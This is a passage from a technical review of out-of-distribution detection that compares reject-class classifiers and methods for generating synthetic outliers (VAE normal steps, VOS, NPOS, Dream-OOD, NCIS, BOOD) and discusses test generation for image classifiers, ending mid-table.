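Here t is the distance travelled and s_c is the slope for that class. The final softmax layer exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If two classes start with equal logits and one slope exceeds the other by 0.1, the probability of the steeper class is 73% after 10 units and 99.3% after 50, and it approaches one as t grows.

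To stay completely unsure far from the data, the classifier would need the logits of all classes to have exactly the same slope in every outward direction. Outliers near the data determine the logits there, but they don't force the slopes to match further out. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-class example using Outlier Exposure, which applies the same kind of loss to real outliers. Confidence first fell with distance from the data and then became high again.

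A reject class is less demanding because its slope only has to be larger than the others, with no need for an exact tie. Training makes this likely, since the reject logit has to rise from the data to the surrounding outliers and may well keep rising beyond them. In their two-dimensional experiments, Vernekar and colleagues found that the classifier assigned the space outside the data to the reject class, though they admit that nothing guarantees this. When they filled the whole square with outliers, neither approach was clearly better, so the advantage of a reject class lies in regions that the outliers don't reach.

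Rashid and colleagues later found a way to guarantee it. They compute the reject logit from the squares of the network's internal features G(x), with weights w that must all be positive:

z_reject = wᵀG(x)² + b

The other logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the reject logit eventually overtakes them. For example, if an ordinary logit is 3u for a feature value u and the reject logit is 0.1u², the reject logit is larger once u exceeds 30. Rashid and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a ReLU network with this reject class rejects almost any input that is far enough away. They add that the problem doesn't arise in networks that use layer normalisation, which keeps the logits bounded.

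These results describe a limit that real images can't reach, because every valid 28 by 28 image is within a distance of 28 from an all-black one. The classifier may or may not become confident again within that distance. The theory explains how a confident classifier can fail but does not predict how often it will.

Lee and colleagues tried a reject class and found it worse than their confidence loss. When trained with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers, the classifier with a reject class accepted nearly every LSUN scene. Its AUROC was 5.6%, compared with 34.8% for the confidence loss, so it nearly always rated the scenes as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the outliers. Presumably the reject class had become a detector of house numbers, and LSUN scenes look even less like house numbers than CIFAR-10 images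 do.

The two findings are compatible because a reject class can cover the whole region outside the data if the outliers surround the data, but may learn something much narrower if the outliers all share an obvious feature. Random normal steps produce faint static all over the image, which could be such a feature.

### The experiment on digits and clothes

Vernekar and colleagues ran their experiment with four sets of familiar data: all ten MNIST digits, all ten Fashion-MNIST classes, the digits 0 to 4, and the first five Fashion-MNIST classes. They trained a conditional VAE with 8 latent dimensions for MNIST or 10 for Fashion-MNIST. They used it to make off-manifold samples, by moving data 0.1 to 1.0 along normal directions, and on-manifold boundary samples, by decoding unusual latent codes. They then trained a classifier on the n familiar classes plus a reject class containing both kinds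 of sample.

The classifier's loss was cross-entropy, the same as the first term above, with a weight of 0.1 on the reject class, so a mistake on a generated sample counted a tenth as much as a mistake on a real image. This makes the classifier less likely to reject real images that resemble generated samples. In a region where the two are equally common, the loss is smallest when the reject class gets a probability of 0.1/1.1, or 9%, instead of the 50% it would get with equal weights, so real images there keep their labels. Five generated samples per real image would raise the 9% to 33%, so the weight matters more as the number of samples grows.

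Each classifier then faced seven or eight sets of unfamiliar inputs:

- the other of the two main datasets, so clothes for a digit classifier and digits for a clothes classifier
- the five held-out classes, in the two versions that used only half of the classes
- EMNIST letters, which are handwritten in the same style as MNIST
- NotMNIST, which consists of letters in many typefaces
- Omniglot, which consists of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets
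- random pixels from a Gaussian distribution, and random pixels from a uniform one
- random points on a sphere in pixel space, centred on the all-black image, with a radius equal to the length of the longest familiar image

The main comparison is with the confident classifier, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN divides the logits of an ordinary classifier by a constant, alters the input slightly to raise the top score, and then uses that score. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class's features inside a trained classifier and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest Gaussian. An appendix adds the plain softmax score and two scores based on dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off. One is an uncertainty score computed from these runs, and the other is mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree.

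Vernekar and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on familiar images and AUROC on one set of unfamiliar images. That set was NotMNIST for the digit classifiers and EMNIST for the clothes classifiers. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector separately for every set of unfamiliar images, which gave those two methods an advantage.

Two other choices favoured their own method. They tried two detection scores, the reject-class probability and the highest probability among the known classes, and reported only whichever did better. They also included the tuning sets in the results. Since NotMNIST and EMNIST both consist of letters, settings chosen on one may suit the other particularly well.

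### Detection results

The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in percent. A good detector has a low FPR95 and a high AUROC. An asterisk marks a set that Vernekar and colleagues also used for tuning.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Reject class | Confident classifier | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 / 100.0 | 7.9 / 98.5 | 0.4 / 99.8 | 94.2 / 86.6 |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 1.6 / 99.6 | 31.0 / 93.0 | 25.7 / 94.4 | 31.2 / 93.2 |
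| MNIST | NotMNIST* | 0.0 / 100.0 | 26.5 / 94.0 | 11.3 / 97.8 | 34.8 / 91.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1 / 98.7 | 87.4 / 67.0 | 70.2 / 76.7 | 2.4 / 99.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST letters* | 6.4 / 97.9 | 87.3 / 61.1 | 83.5 / 66.6 | 10.1 / 98.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.8 / 99.7 | 78.9 / 73.7 | 80.2 / 69.3 | 7.2 / 97.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.0 / 99.8 | 59.8 / 85.6 | 9.6 / 97.9 | 58.4 / 83.2 |
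| Fashion-MNIST | uniform noise | 0.2 / 99.8 | 71.0 / 88.6 | 99.4 / 74.7 | 1.7 / 98.9 |
| Digits 0–4 | digits 5–9 | 23.0 / 93.8 | 21.9 / 92.9 | 20.4 / 93.4 | 50.0 / 92.3 |
| Digits 0–4 | EMNIST letters | 3.7 / 99.1 | 22.1 / 92.9 | 26.4 / 92.3 | 12.9 / 96.9 |
| Clothes 0–4 | clothes 5–9 | 19.7 / 92.5 | 55.8 / 89.5 | 29.2 / 92.1 | 75.8 / 79.5 |

In 30 comparisons with the three main competing methods, the reject class had the lowest FPR95 in 17, tied for lowest in 9 and did worse than at least one competitor in 4. Most of the ties involve noise that nearly every detector rejects perfectly.

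Adding a reject class helps most when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones but come from a different dataset. An MNIST classifier with a reject class accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, while the competing methods accepted between a quarter and a third. With all ten Fashion-MNIST classes as the familiar data, the confident classifier accepted more than half of every unfamiliar set except Gaussian noise, and ODIN did well only on Gaussian noise and Omniglot. The classifier with a reject class accepted at most 6.4% of any unfamiliar set.

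The Mahalanobis detector did better than the reject class at telling digits from clothes when clothes were the familiar data (2.4% against 4.1%), and also on the sphere (0.0% against 0.6%). But its results were very erratic. With MNIST as the familiar data, it accepted 94.2% of clothes and 98.5% of Omniglot characters, even though it and ODIN were the only detectors tuned separately for each set.

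The competing methods may not have performed as well as they can. ODIN with a temperature constant of one and no alteration of the input is the softmax score, so careful tuning should prevent it from doing much worse than that score. Yet when the classifier of five clothing classes was tested on digits, ODIN wrongly accepted 53.5% of them and plain softmax 44.9%. On MNIST, the confident classifier did not beat plain softmax on any of the seven sets. Lee and colleagues had reported that it consistently beat softmax on colour images, so either their GAN worked badly on digits or it needed more tuning.

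Held-out digits are the hardest test and the most informative one. Digits 5 to 9 come from the same collection as 0 to 4, with the same pens, sizes and positioning, so a detector can't rely on superficial differences. Here five of the six rivals had a lower FPR95 than the reject class:

| Detector | Digits 5–9 accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 23.0% | 93.8% |
| Confident classifier | 21.9% | 92.9% |
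| ODIN | 20.4% | 93.4% |
| Plain softmax | 18.2% | 94.2% |
| Dropout | 15.7% | 94.8% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 15.3% | 94.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 50.0% | 92.3% |

MNIST has about 4,900 test images of these digits, so the sampling error in each figure is only about 0.6 percentage points. Differences between training runs could be larger, and Vernekar and colleagues give no error bars. The AUROC figures are otherwise close together. The safest reading is that the reject class did not help with new digits, even though it was trained on samples that are supposed to trace the edge of the familiar ones.

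On the held-out clothes, the classifier has a lower FPR95 than ODIN (19.7% against 29.2%) but nearly the same AUROC (92.5% against 92.1%), so its advantage depends on where one sets the threshold.

The noise tests support the argument for a reject class. An image of uniform noise is typically at a distance of about 14 from a Fashion-MNIST image, far beyond the longest normal step of 1.0. The classifier with a reject class nevertheless accepted only 0.2% of such images, compared with 71.0% for the confident classifier and 96.9% for plain softmax. It accepted 0.6% of the points on the sphere, while the confident classifier accepted 99.3%. In this case, training the classifier to reject inputs near the clothing images also led it to reject distant ones, as Vernekar and colleagues had hoped. MNIST provides less evidence because plain softmax rejected all the uniform noise and nearly all the points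 on the sphere.

Accuracy on familiar images changed little. It fell from 99.8% to 99.5% on the digits 0 to 4, which more than doubled a small error rate, and rose from 94.2% to 94.8% on the five clothing classes.

### A GAN on a sphere

Vernekar and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over the confident classifier to better coverage of the edge of the data. They support this with a three-dimensional toy example in which two classes lie on opposite parts of a sphere's surface.

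Lee and colleagues showed in two dimensions that their GAN could trace the edge of two clusters. But they first trained the classifier on outliers from a square around the data, and kept it fixed while training the GAN. The classifier therefore already contained information about where the edge was, and the generator only had to find it. In practice nobody has such outliers before training the GAN, because the GAN is meant to produce them.

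Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN and the classifier jointly from scratch. After a lot of tuning, the GAN produced points close to the data, but they bunched together and left much of the edge uncovered. They had found the same problem in two dimensions. It probably occurs because the objective rewards points that are near the data and that the classifier is uncertain about, but doesn't reward spreading them out.

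Samples from the VAE surrounded the data on the sphere much better than samples from the GAN. This is partly by design, because every normal step starts from a different training point. The advantage also doesn't depend on delicate training. But the comparison was made only by eye, and good coverage in three dimensions is little evidence of good coverage in 776 normal dimensions.

### What the experiment leaves out

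Vernekar and colleagues use different outliers and a different loss from the confident classifier. They interpret their better results as evidence that their outliers are more diverse, but the reject class could explain some or all of the improvement. Training a classifier with a reject class on the GAN's images, or with the confidence loss on the VAE's samples, would have separated the two explanations.

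The paper also does not separate the effects of the two kinds of sample. Vernekar and colleagues mention a "substantial gain" from adding on-manifold boundary samples but give no figures with and without them. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in normal directions. Letters differ from digits in their strokes, which the boundary samples alter, whereas normal steps mostly add faint static. The boundary samples may well have produced most of the improvement on letters, with the off-manifold samples mainly helping with noise.

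The paper also lacks the comparison with isotropic noise mentioned earlier. If isotropic noise worked as well as normal steps, the VAE would still be useful for the boundary samples, but its Jacobian would be unnecessary.

Four more training runs on each dataset would answer most of these questions:

1. a reject class trained on off-manifold samples only
2. a reject class trained on on-manifold boundary samples only
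3. a reject class trained on boundary samples together with isotropic noise of length 0.1 to 1.0
4. the confidence loss, trained on both kinds of VAE sample

Each would need several repeats to measure the variation between runs. On images this small, that is a modest amount of computing.

### Replications and later use

Vernekar and colleagues left colour image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for future work. Vernekar's 2020 master's thesis on the same method, *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation*, also reports results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Code for both the paper and the thesis is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication or an extension to colour images.

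Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, describe the method of Vernekar and colleagues and the confident classifier as "only suitable for small toy datasets", but they test neither. The description is too harsh for the confident classifier, which Lee and colleagues used on colour photographs with a 13-layer network. Pei and colleagues also write that its joint training harms classification, but Lee and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on house numbers. The method of Vernekar and colleagues has been tried only on small datasets, but that doesn't show that it would fail on larger ones.

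On small datasets, the reject-class method may work better than a detector that Pei and colleagues trained on outliers generated in the space of a classifier's internal features. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and a mixture of MNIST and Omniglot as the unfamiliar data, their detector accepted 9.2% of the mixture, while plain softmax accepted 59.8%. If the mixture is half MNIST and half Omniglot, the corresponding figures from Vernekar and colleagues are 2.1% for the reject class and 61.8% for softmax. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the similar softmax figures suggest that the two tests were about equally hard.

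More researchers have used a reject class than have used this way of generating training examples for it. Rashid and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a reject class trained on real outlier images performed as well as the best detectors of the time, and they also train their own version on a separate collection of outliers. Using real images removes the need to generate outliers, but the classifier may learn to reject that collection and little else, a problem Lee and colleagues ran into with house numbers.

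## Other ways of generating outliers near the data

A normal step makes an outlier by altering the pixels of a real image. Most later methods instead alter the features a classifier computes or the codes that control an image generator. "Near the data" means something different for pixels, features and codes, and each method relies on its own assumption. Several of the later methods work on colour photographs, but normal steps appear not to have been tested on them.

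### Pixel space

The simplest alternatives also operate on pixels. Adding isotropic noise to an image gives almost the same result as taking a random normal step, as explained earlier. One can also blend two images or sample outliers from a generative model, such as the GAN of Lee and colleagues.

In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared several sources of outliers on one task. They trained an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a photograph, on 20 kinds of object, then measured how well it told these apart from other kinds.

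| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Two objects blended pixel by pixel | 61.2–64.0% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Regions of the training photographs with no labelled object | 63.5–77.3% |
| Features of familiar objects plus noise | 66.7–68.0% |
| Pure noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| Unlikely features (VOS) | 88.7% |
| Real objects from another collection | 90.2% |

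Badly chosen outliers were much worse than none. Blending also made the detector worse at finding familiar objects. A likely reason is that blends and slightly noisy features still resemble familiar objects, so the detector learns to reject some familiar objects too. The GAN's images made no difference to AUROC.

### A classifier's feature space

Just before its final layer, a classifier has reduced an image to a list of numbers, its features. VOS makes outliers directly in this space, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space and needs no generative model:

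1. During training, keep the latest 1,000 feature vectors of each class.
2. Compute each class's mean and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, which gives a Gaussian for each class.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one.
4. Train a small extra network to separate these vectors from real ones by their energy.

The energy is a single number computed from the K logits:

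E = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Logits of (8, 1, 0) give an energy of −8.0, and logits of (1, 1, 0) give −1.9. Low energy means that at least one class fits the input strongly.

In VOS, "near the boundary" means at the edge of a fitted Gaussian. A Gaussian spreads its samples mostly along the directions in which the data vary most, so these outliers are more like the on-manifold boundary samples of Vernekar and colleagues than the samples they generate by moving data along normal directions. The outliers also stay close to the data. With 512 features, a typical vector is about 22.6 standard deviations from its class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 is only about 12% farther out.

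Du and colleagues also tried putting their outliers in an extra class, as Vernekar and colleagues do. FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3%, which is worse than the 56.9% for a detector that used the energy score without outliers. On a set of driving scenes, FPR95 rose from 44.3% to 53.0%. The advantage of a reject class on small grey-scale images may therefore not extend to photographs.

Like the boundary samples of Vernekar and colleagues, VOS outliers miss any gap between two styles of the same class, because both methods assume a single Gaussian per class. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, avoid this assumption. Their method, NPOS, works as follows:

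1. Scale every feature vector to length one.
2. Measure the distance from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k between 100 and 500, and select the most isolated vectors.
3. Make several copies of each selected vector and add Gaussian noise to them.
4. Keep the copy that is farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour.
5. Train a small network to separate the chosen copies from real features.

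Here, "near the boundary" means close to a real example that has few neighbours. The noise is isotropic, and the method doesn't distinguish tangent directions from normal ones. Step 4 partly makes up for this by discarding copies that moved towards other data, but *OVOR* (2024), a study of classifiers that learn new classes in stages, notes that NPOS can still return "outliers" that lie among the training examples.

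Tao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large network already trained to match images with captions. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, NPOS had an FPR95 of only 5.8%, compared with 15.1% for VOS trained with the same classification loss, which pulls each class into a tight cluster. With an ordinary classification loss, the FPR95 of NPOS rose to 17.9%, the same as that of a nearest-neighbour detector that used no outliers.

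With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the advantage was much smaller (37.9% for NPOS against 42.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector). NPOS was worse on two of the four sets of unfamiliar images, both made up of scene photographs.

Both methods assume that unfamiliar images produce features like the artificial ones. This is hard to check because an artificial feature vector may not correspond to any image.

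### The null space of the last layer

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of energy-based detectors, using the same linear algebra that defines normal directions. The last layer computes the logits as Wᵀh, where h is the feature vector and W is a weight matrix. If two inputs have features that differ by δ, and Wᵀδ = 0, they have the same logits and therefore the same energy.

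For example, suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features, h₁ and h₂. The feature vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are far apart, but both give logits of (2, 1) and an energy of −2.3, so no threshold on the energy can separate them.

Such directions exist whenever there are more features than classes. They form a null space, but not the one that the normal-step method uses:

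| | Decoder's Jacobian | Classifier's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Jᵀv = 0 | Wᵀδ = 0 |
| Space | pixels | features |
| Example | 784 pixels − 8 latent numbers = 776 dimensions | 512 features − 100 classes = 412 dimensions |
| Effect of a small move | leaves the learned manifold | leaves every logit unchanged |
| Varies from image to image | yes | no |

A detector should detect a move in the first null space but cannot detect one in the second. A move can be of both kinds, because a normal step in pixel space may change the features only in directions that the last layer ignores.

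A digit classifier has ten logits, so at any image, small steps along at least 766 of the 776 normal dimensions leave all ten unchanged to first order. An energy-based detector computes its score from these logits, so it can respond to such steps only through the network's curvature.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues also consider directions in feature space that barely change the logits. For a feature difference of a given length outside the null space, the smallest singular value of W determines the smallest possible change in the logits. If that value is 0.01, a difference of length 50 may change the logits by only 0.5.

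They propose two kinds of remedy. The first is an extra linear layer that reduces the features to a shorter list with a smaller null space. The second is a training penalty on either a small minimum singular value or a large ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

The extra linear layer in the first remedy can't reduce the number of directions that the classifier ignores in the original features, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Any benefit from it must come from its effect on training. The remedies do seem to help overall, as FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 28.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 42.8% on CIFAR-100.

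### Images from a diffusion model

Stable Diffusion represents each word of a text prompt as a vector called a token embedding. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, make outliers by replacing the vector for a class name with one that is slightly wrong. Their method, Dream-OOD, has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the vector for each training image is most similar to the token embedding of its own class name.
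2. Select isolated vectors and add noise to them, as in NPOS.
3. Put each new vector into a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a …", in place of the class name.
4. Generate 1,000 images per class, and train the classifier to separate them from real images by their energy.

This method moves the data in a latent space and then decodes the result, so people can look at the outliers. As the variance of the noise increases, pictures based on "jellyfish" gradually stop looking like jellyfish.

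Simpler changes to the prompt worked less well than Dream-OOD, which had an average FPR95 of 40.3% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Adding noise directly to the class-name vector gave 45.3%, and averaging the vectors of two classes gave 43.4%. Generating pictures of other classes by name was worst, at 49.9%, even though those pictures do show unfamiliar things. This supports the idea that outliers close to the data are more useful than arbitrary ones.

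Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that nothing forces Dream-OOD's encoder to agree with the image generator. A vector that the encoder places among familiar images may produce a strange picture, and the reverse can also happen. Their method, NCIS, is the closest relative of a normal step among the diffusion methods:

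1. For each training image, adjust the class-name vector until Stable Diffusion is more likely to generate that image.
2. Train an invertible network to re-express these vectors so that some of its outputs, called invariants, stay close to zero for every image of a class. The other outputs describe how the images vary.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each class's outputs and add a small amount of variance in every direction. The addition is large compared with the natural spread of the invariants but small compared with that of the other outputs.
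4. Draw unlikely points, convert them back to prompt vectors, and generate images.

The bowl from earlier has the invariant x₃ − x₁² − x₂², which is zero everywhere on its surface. Changing an invariant therefore moves a point off the surface, but not necessarily at right angles to it. NCIS uses maps like the one from (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₃ − x₁² − x₂², x₁, x₂). Raising the first output by 0.5 and keeping the others fixed moves (1, 0, 1) straight up to (1, 0, 1.5), which is only about 0.21 from the bowl. A normal step of the same length would end 0.5 from the bowl.

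NCIS reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 10.8%, but much of the improvement may not come from geometry. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, so the generated images must be shrunk before training. Doorenbos and colleagues found that changing the shrinking method alone lowered FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5% for outliers generated with Dream-OOD's method. Further changes in that series of experiments brought it down to 12.8%. Resizing choices accounted for 21 of the 36 percentage points of total reduction, while replacing linear invariants with curved ones contributed only 1.6. The researchers conclude that detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on what the images show.

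*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary differently. It starts from Dream-OOD's image vectors and counts the small steps along the gradient of the classifier's loss needed to change each vector's predicted class. It keeps the 5% of vectors that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary and two steps beyond it, and generates images from the resulting vectors.

The boundary in BOOD separates two known classes, rather than separating the data from everything else. Using it to generate outliers assumes that an image between two classes belongs to neither. Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, warn against treating uncertainty about a label as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Also, a vector moved too far becomes a normal example of the second class.

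Moving the vectors is essential. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected vectors without moving them, AUROC fell to 7.8%. The detector nearly always rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one, presumably because it had learned to reject ordinary images. Choosing vectors close to a class boundary also helps, since moving randomly chosen vectors gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method.

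Because all three diffusion methods rely on Stable Diffusion's decoder, they also miss pixel-level defects that a normal step in pixel space can produce.

### Text

Words are discrete, so a small step away from a sentence is usually not another sentence. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) instead alter the numerical vectors that represent the words. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort texts into categories.

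The method makes an off-manifold sample by adding a little random noise to a text's vectors and then taking one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. It rescales the total change so that the largest change to any single number is 0.001. The classifier learns to spread its scores evenly over all categories on these samples. The method also makes on-manifold samples by moving a text's vectors a smaller distance towards those of another text and mixing the two labels.

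This method doesn't use a decoder or compute a normal space. Kong and colleagues assume that the direction of greatest error leads off the manifold, and cite image experiments by Stutz and colleagues as support. The assumption is weaker for text, because *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* casts doubt on whether word vectors lie on a smooth surface.

They scored detection by averaging F1 over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. The familiar data were posts from internet newsgroups.

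| Training | Unfamiliar: film reviews | Unfamiliar: five held-out newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Off-manifold samples only | 55.4 | 6.2 |
| On-manifold samples only, best setting | 43.9 | 7.9 |
| Both | 63.9 | 9.7 |

Off-manifold samples helped more with text from a different source, while on-manifold samples helped more with new topics from the same source. Vernekar and colleagues found a similar pattern on images, with large gains on letters and none on held-out digits. Both results suggest that off-manifold samples help more with a change of source than with a new class.

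The step length also mattered, because steps that were too short made the classifier underconfident on familiar text and steps that were too long weakened detection.

### How generated outliers compare on photographs

The next table gives average FPR95 for detectors that all use a ResNet-34. The familiar data are either CIFAR-100 or 100 classes of ImageNet, and the unfamiliar data are images of house numbers, scenes, textures, plants and animals from other datasets. ViM checks for feature components in directions in which familiar data vary little, and ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the energy.

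| Detector | Generated outliers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | no | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| ViM | no | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | no | 74.3% | 41.4% |
| ReAct | no | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | yes | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| VOS | yes | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | yes | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | yes | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| NCIS | yes | 10.8% | 33.9% |
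| BOOD | yes | 10.7% | 35.4% |

The best generated outliers beat every method that needs no extra training, but the advantage is 57 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and only 7 on ImageNet-100. The smaller figure may be more trustworthy, because the resizing experiments suggest that low-level traces of shrinking could inflate results on tiny images.

VOS and NPOS did not beat the best of the simpler methods on ImageNet-100. On the same dataset, adding the remedies from *FEVER-OOD* to Dream-OOD lowered its FPR95 from 39.3% to 36.5%, about as much as a better generator did.

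Results also vary widely between test sets, which is not visible in the averages. On CIFAR-100, BOOD accepted 2.1% of LSUN scenes and 40.6% of Places365 scenes, while NCIS accepted 21.7% and 8.7%. On ImageNet-100, BOOD accepted 51.9% of textures and NCIS 44.8%, compared with 12.9% for nearest neighbours. Diffusion outliers are mostly pictures of odd objects, so training on them may not prepare a detector well for images that contain no object.

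The choice of network can matter more than the choice of outliers. NCIS improved from about 35% to 22% on ImageNet-100 when Doorenbos and colleagues replaced the ResNet-34 with ConvNeXt, a larger and more modern network. NPOS fell from 44.0% to 5.8% with CLIP.

These comparisons are not independent tests, because the developers of NCIS and BOOD ran their own methods and reused published figures for the older ones. The diffusion methods also benefit from data outside the familiar set, since Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned images. Their developers are therefore being generous when they describe these methods as using only familiar data.

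None of the detectors in the table trained on real outliers. *VOS* compared real outliers directly with synthetic ones and found real outliers slightly better, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 88.7%, but that comparison is from 2022 and covers object detection. On CIFAR-10, VOS had an FPR95 of 22–25%, while the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on real outlier photographs had 3.6–6.6%. Those two experiments were not matched, and VOS is older than the diffusion methods. Real outliers are probably still better when a suitable collection exists, but the 2025 results don't settle the question.

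None of these comparisons include normal-direction sampling, and its results on small grey-scale images don't show how it would rank on photographs. Good early results may not carry over. The GAN of Lee and colleagues improved on plain softmax in their own experiments but did worse on both datasets in the table. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, from 79.0% to 70.1% on CIFAR-100. These results give some support to the criticism by Pei and colleagues that such methods suit only small datasets.

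## Using off-manifold inputs as tests

The seventh premise also covers using off-manifold inputs only for testing, because a detector's response to them might predict how well it will handle unfamiliar inputs in use. Vernekar and colleagues used their samples only for training, so their results don't show whether this works. But software engineers have been generating test inputs for image classifiers for years, and they have already encountered most of the problems that would arise with tests made from normal steps.

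### What a test input needs

A tester can't tell whether a system failed a test without knowing the right answer. Engineers call the difficulty of finding that answer the oracle problem. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, explain that most generators avoid this problem by slightly changing an image with a known label, on the assumption that the label still applies.

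A tester should also have some reason to expect a fault. Off-manifold inputs meet this condition because ordinary test data can't show how a model behaves away from the data manifold. The earlier classifier computes x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is zero in all real data. A model that computes only x₁ agrees with it on every real example, but a step of 0.1 along x₂ makes their outputs differ by 0.3.

*How to track your tangent space* proves a more general result while studying the internal activations of language models. For any smooth function, there is another with the same values on the manifold but a different average rate of change in the normal directions. The difference can be almost anything, provided it doesn't affect directions tangent to the manifold nearly everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can represent the altered function. The study also found that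 trained networks' behaviour in the normal directions is informative rather than arbitrary, probably because training favours simple functions. Two detectors with equal scores on real data may therefore behave similarly off the manifold, but confirming this requires testing them on off-manifold inputs.

Finally, testers need to measure what their tests cover, since a thousand nearly identical tests are little more useful than one. For ordinary software, they often measure the share of the program's statements that the tests run. A common equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold on at least one test.

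### Testing a classifier and testing its detector

An off-manifold input can be a good test of the detector that screens a classifier's inputs even when it is a bad test of the classifier itself. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, explain why by comparing networks with ordinary programs. A careful program checks its input, then either processes it or returns an error. A neural classifier has no separate check and runs every input through much the same neurons. If it labels a picture of static as a 4, that reveals little about how well it classifies digits.

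Dola and colleagues suggest a "defensive" design, in which an OOD detector checks each input before the classifier processes it. Engineers would then test the classifier only on in-distribution inputs, and the detector on a broader range, because it has to accept in-distribution inputs and reject the others. Inputs moved along a normal should be among the detector's tests. They are fair tests of the classifier only if they keep their labels, which depends on the length and kind of step.

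The test generators of the time did not make this distinction. Dola and colleagues studied three of them, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on four classifiers of MNIST digits and four of house numbers. All three search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that activate new neurons.

To judge whether a generated test was valid, Dola and colleagues trained a VAE on the same images as the classifier. Its decoder outputs a probability distribution for each pixel, which gives a probability of reconstructing the original image. They counted a test as invalid if this probability fell below the threshold that best separated real digits from Fashion-MNIST clothes. For house numbers, they used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of clothes.

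On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid, while DeepXplore's invalid rate on MNIST ranged from under 1% for one type of alteration to over 90% for another.

Invalid tests also inflated coverage. On a small digit classifier with 52 neurons, valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, for a coverage of 0.692. Adding invalid tests raised the total to 42 neurons, or 0.808, so a tester who aims for high coverage has an incentive to keep invalid tests. Across all classifiers, generators and four coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones 72% of the time. That figure includes DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare, and drops to about 59% without it.

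Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, which keeps the search close to images like those the VAE was trained on. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Someone testing a detector could reverse the sign of the new term to search for images that have low probability under the VAE but that the detector accepts.

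### Tests that stay on the manifold

Another way to try to keep tests valid is to stay on the learned manifold. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) pick a label, draw a random code, and decode the two together into an image with a conditional VAE. The chosen label is the right answer, so any other output from the classifier counts as a failure.

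Codes drawn from a standard normal distribution may miss the regions where the codes of real images lie. Byun and colleagues therefore train a second VAE on the codes of the first and use it to turn random draws into realistic codes. The same technique might improve the on-manifold boundary samples of Vernekar and colleagues, who assume each class's codes are Gaussian.

Byun and colleagues compared random codes with a search for codes that make the classifier uncertain. They ran each method until it had found 1,000 apparent failures, then people checked whether each image matched its label.

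| Dataset and method | Images generated | Time | Valid, of 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random codes | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
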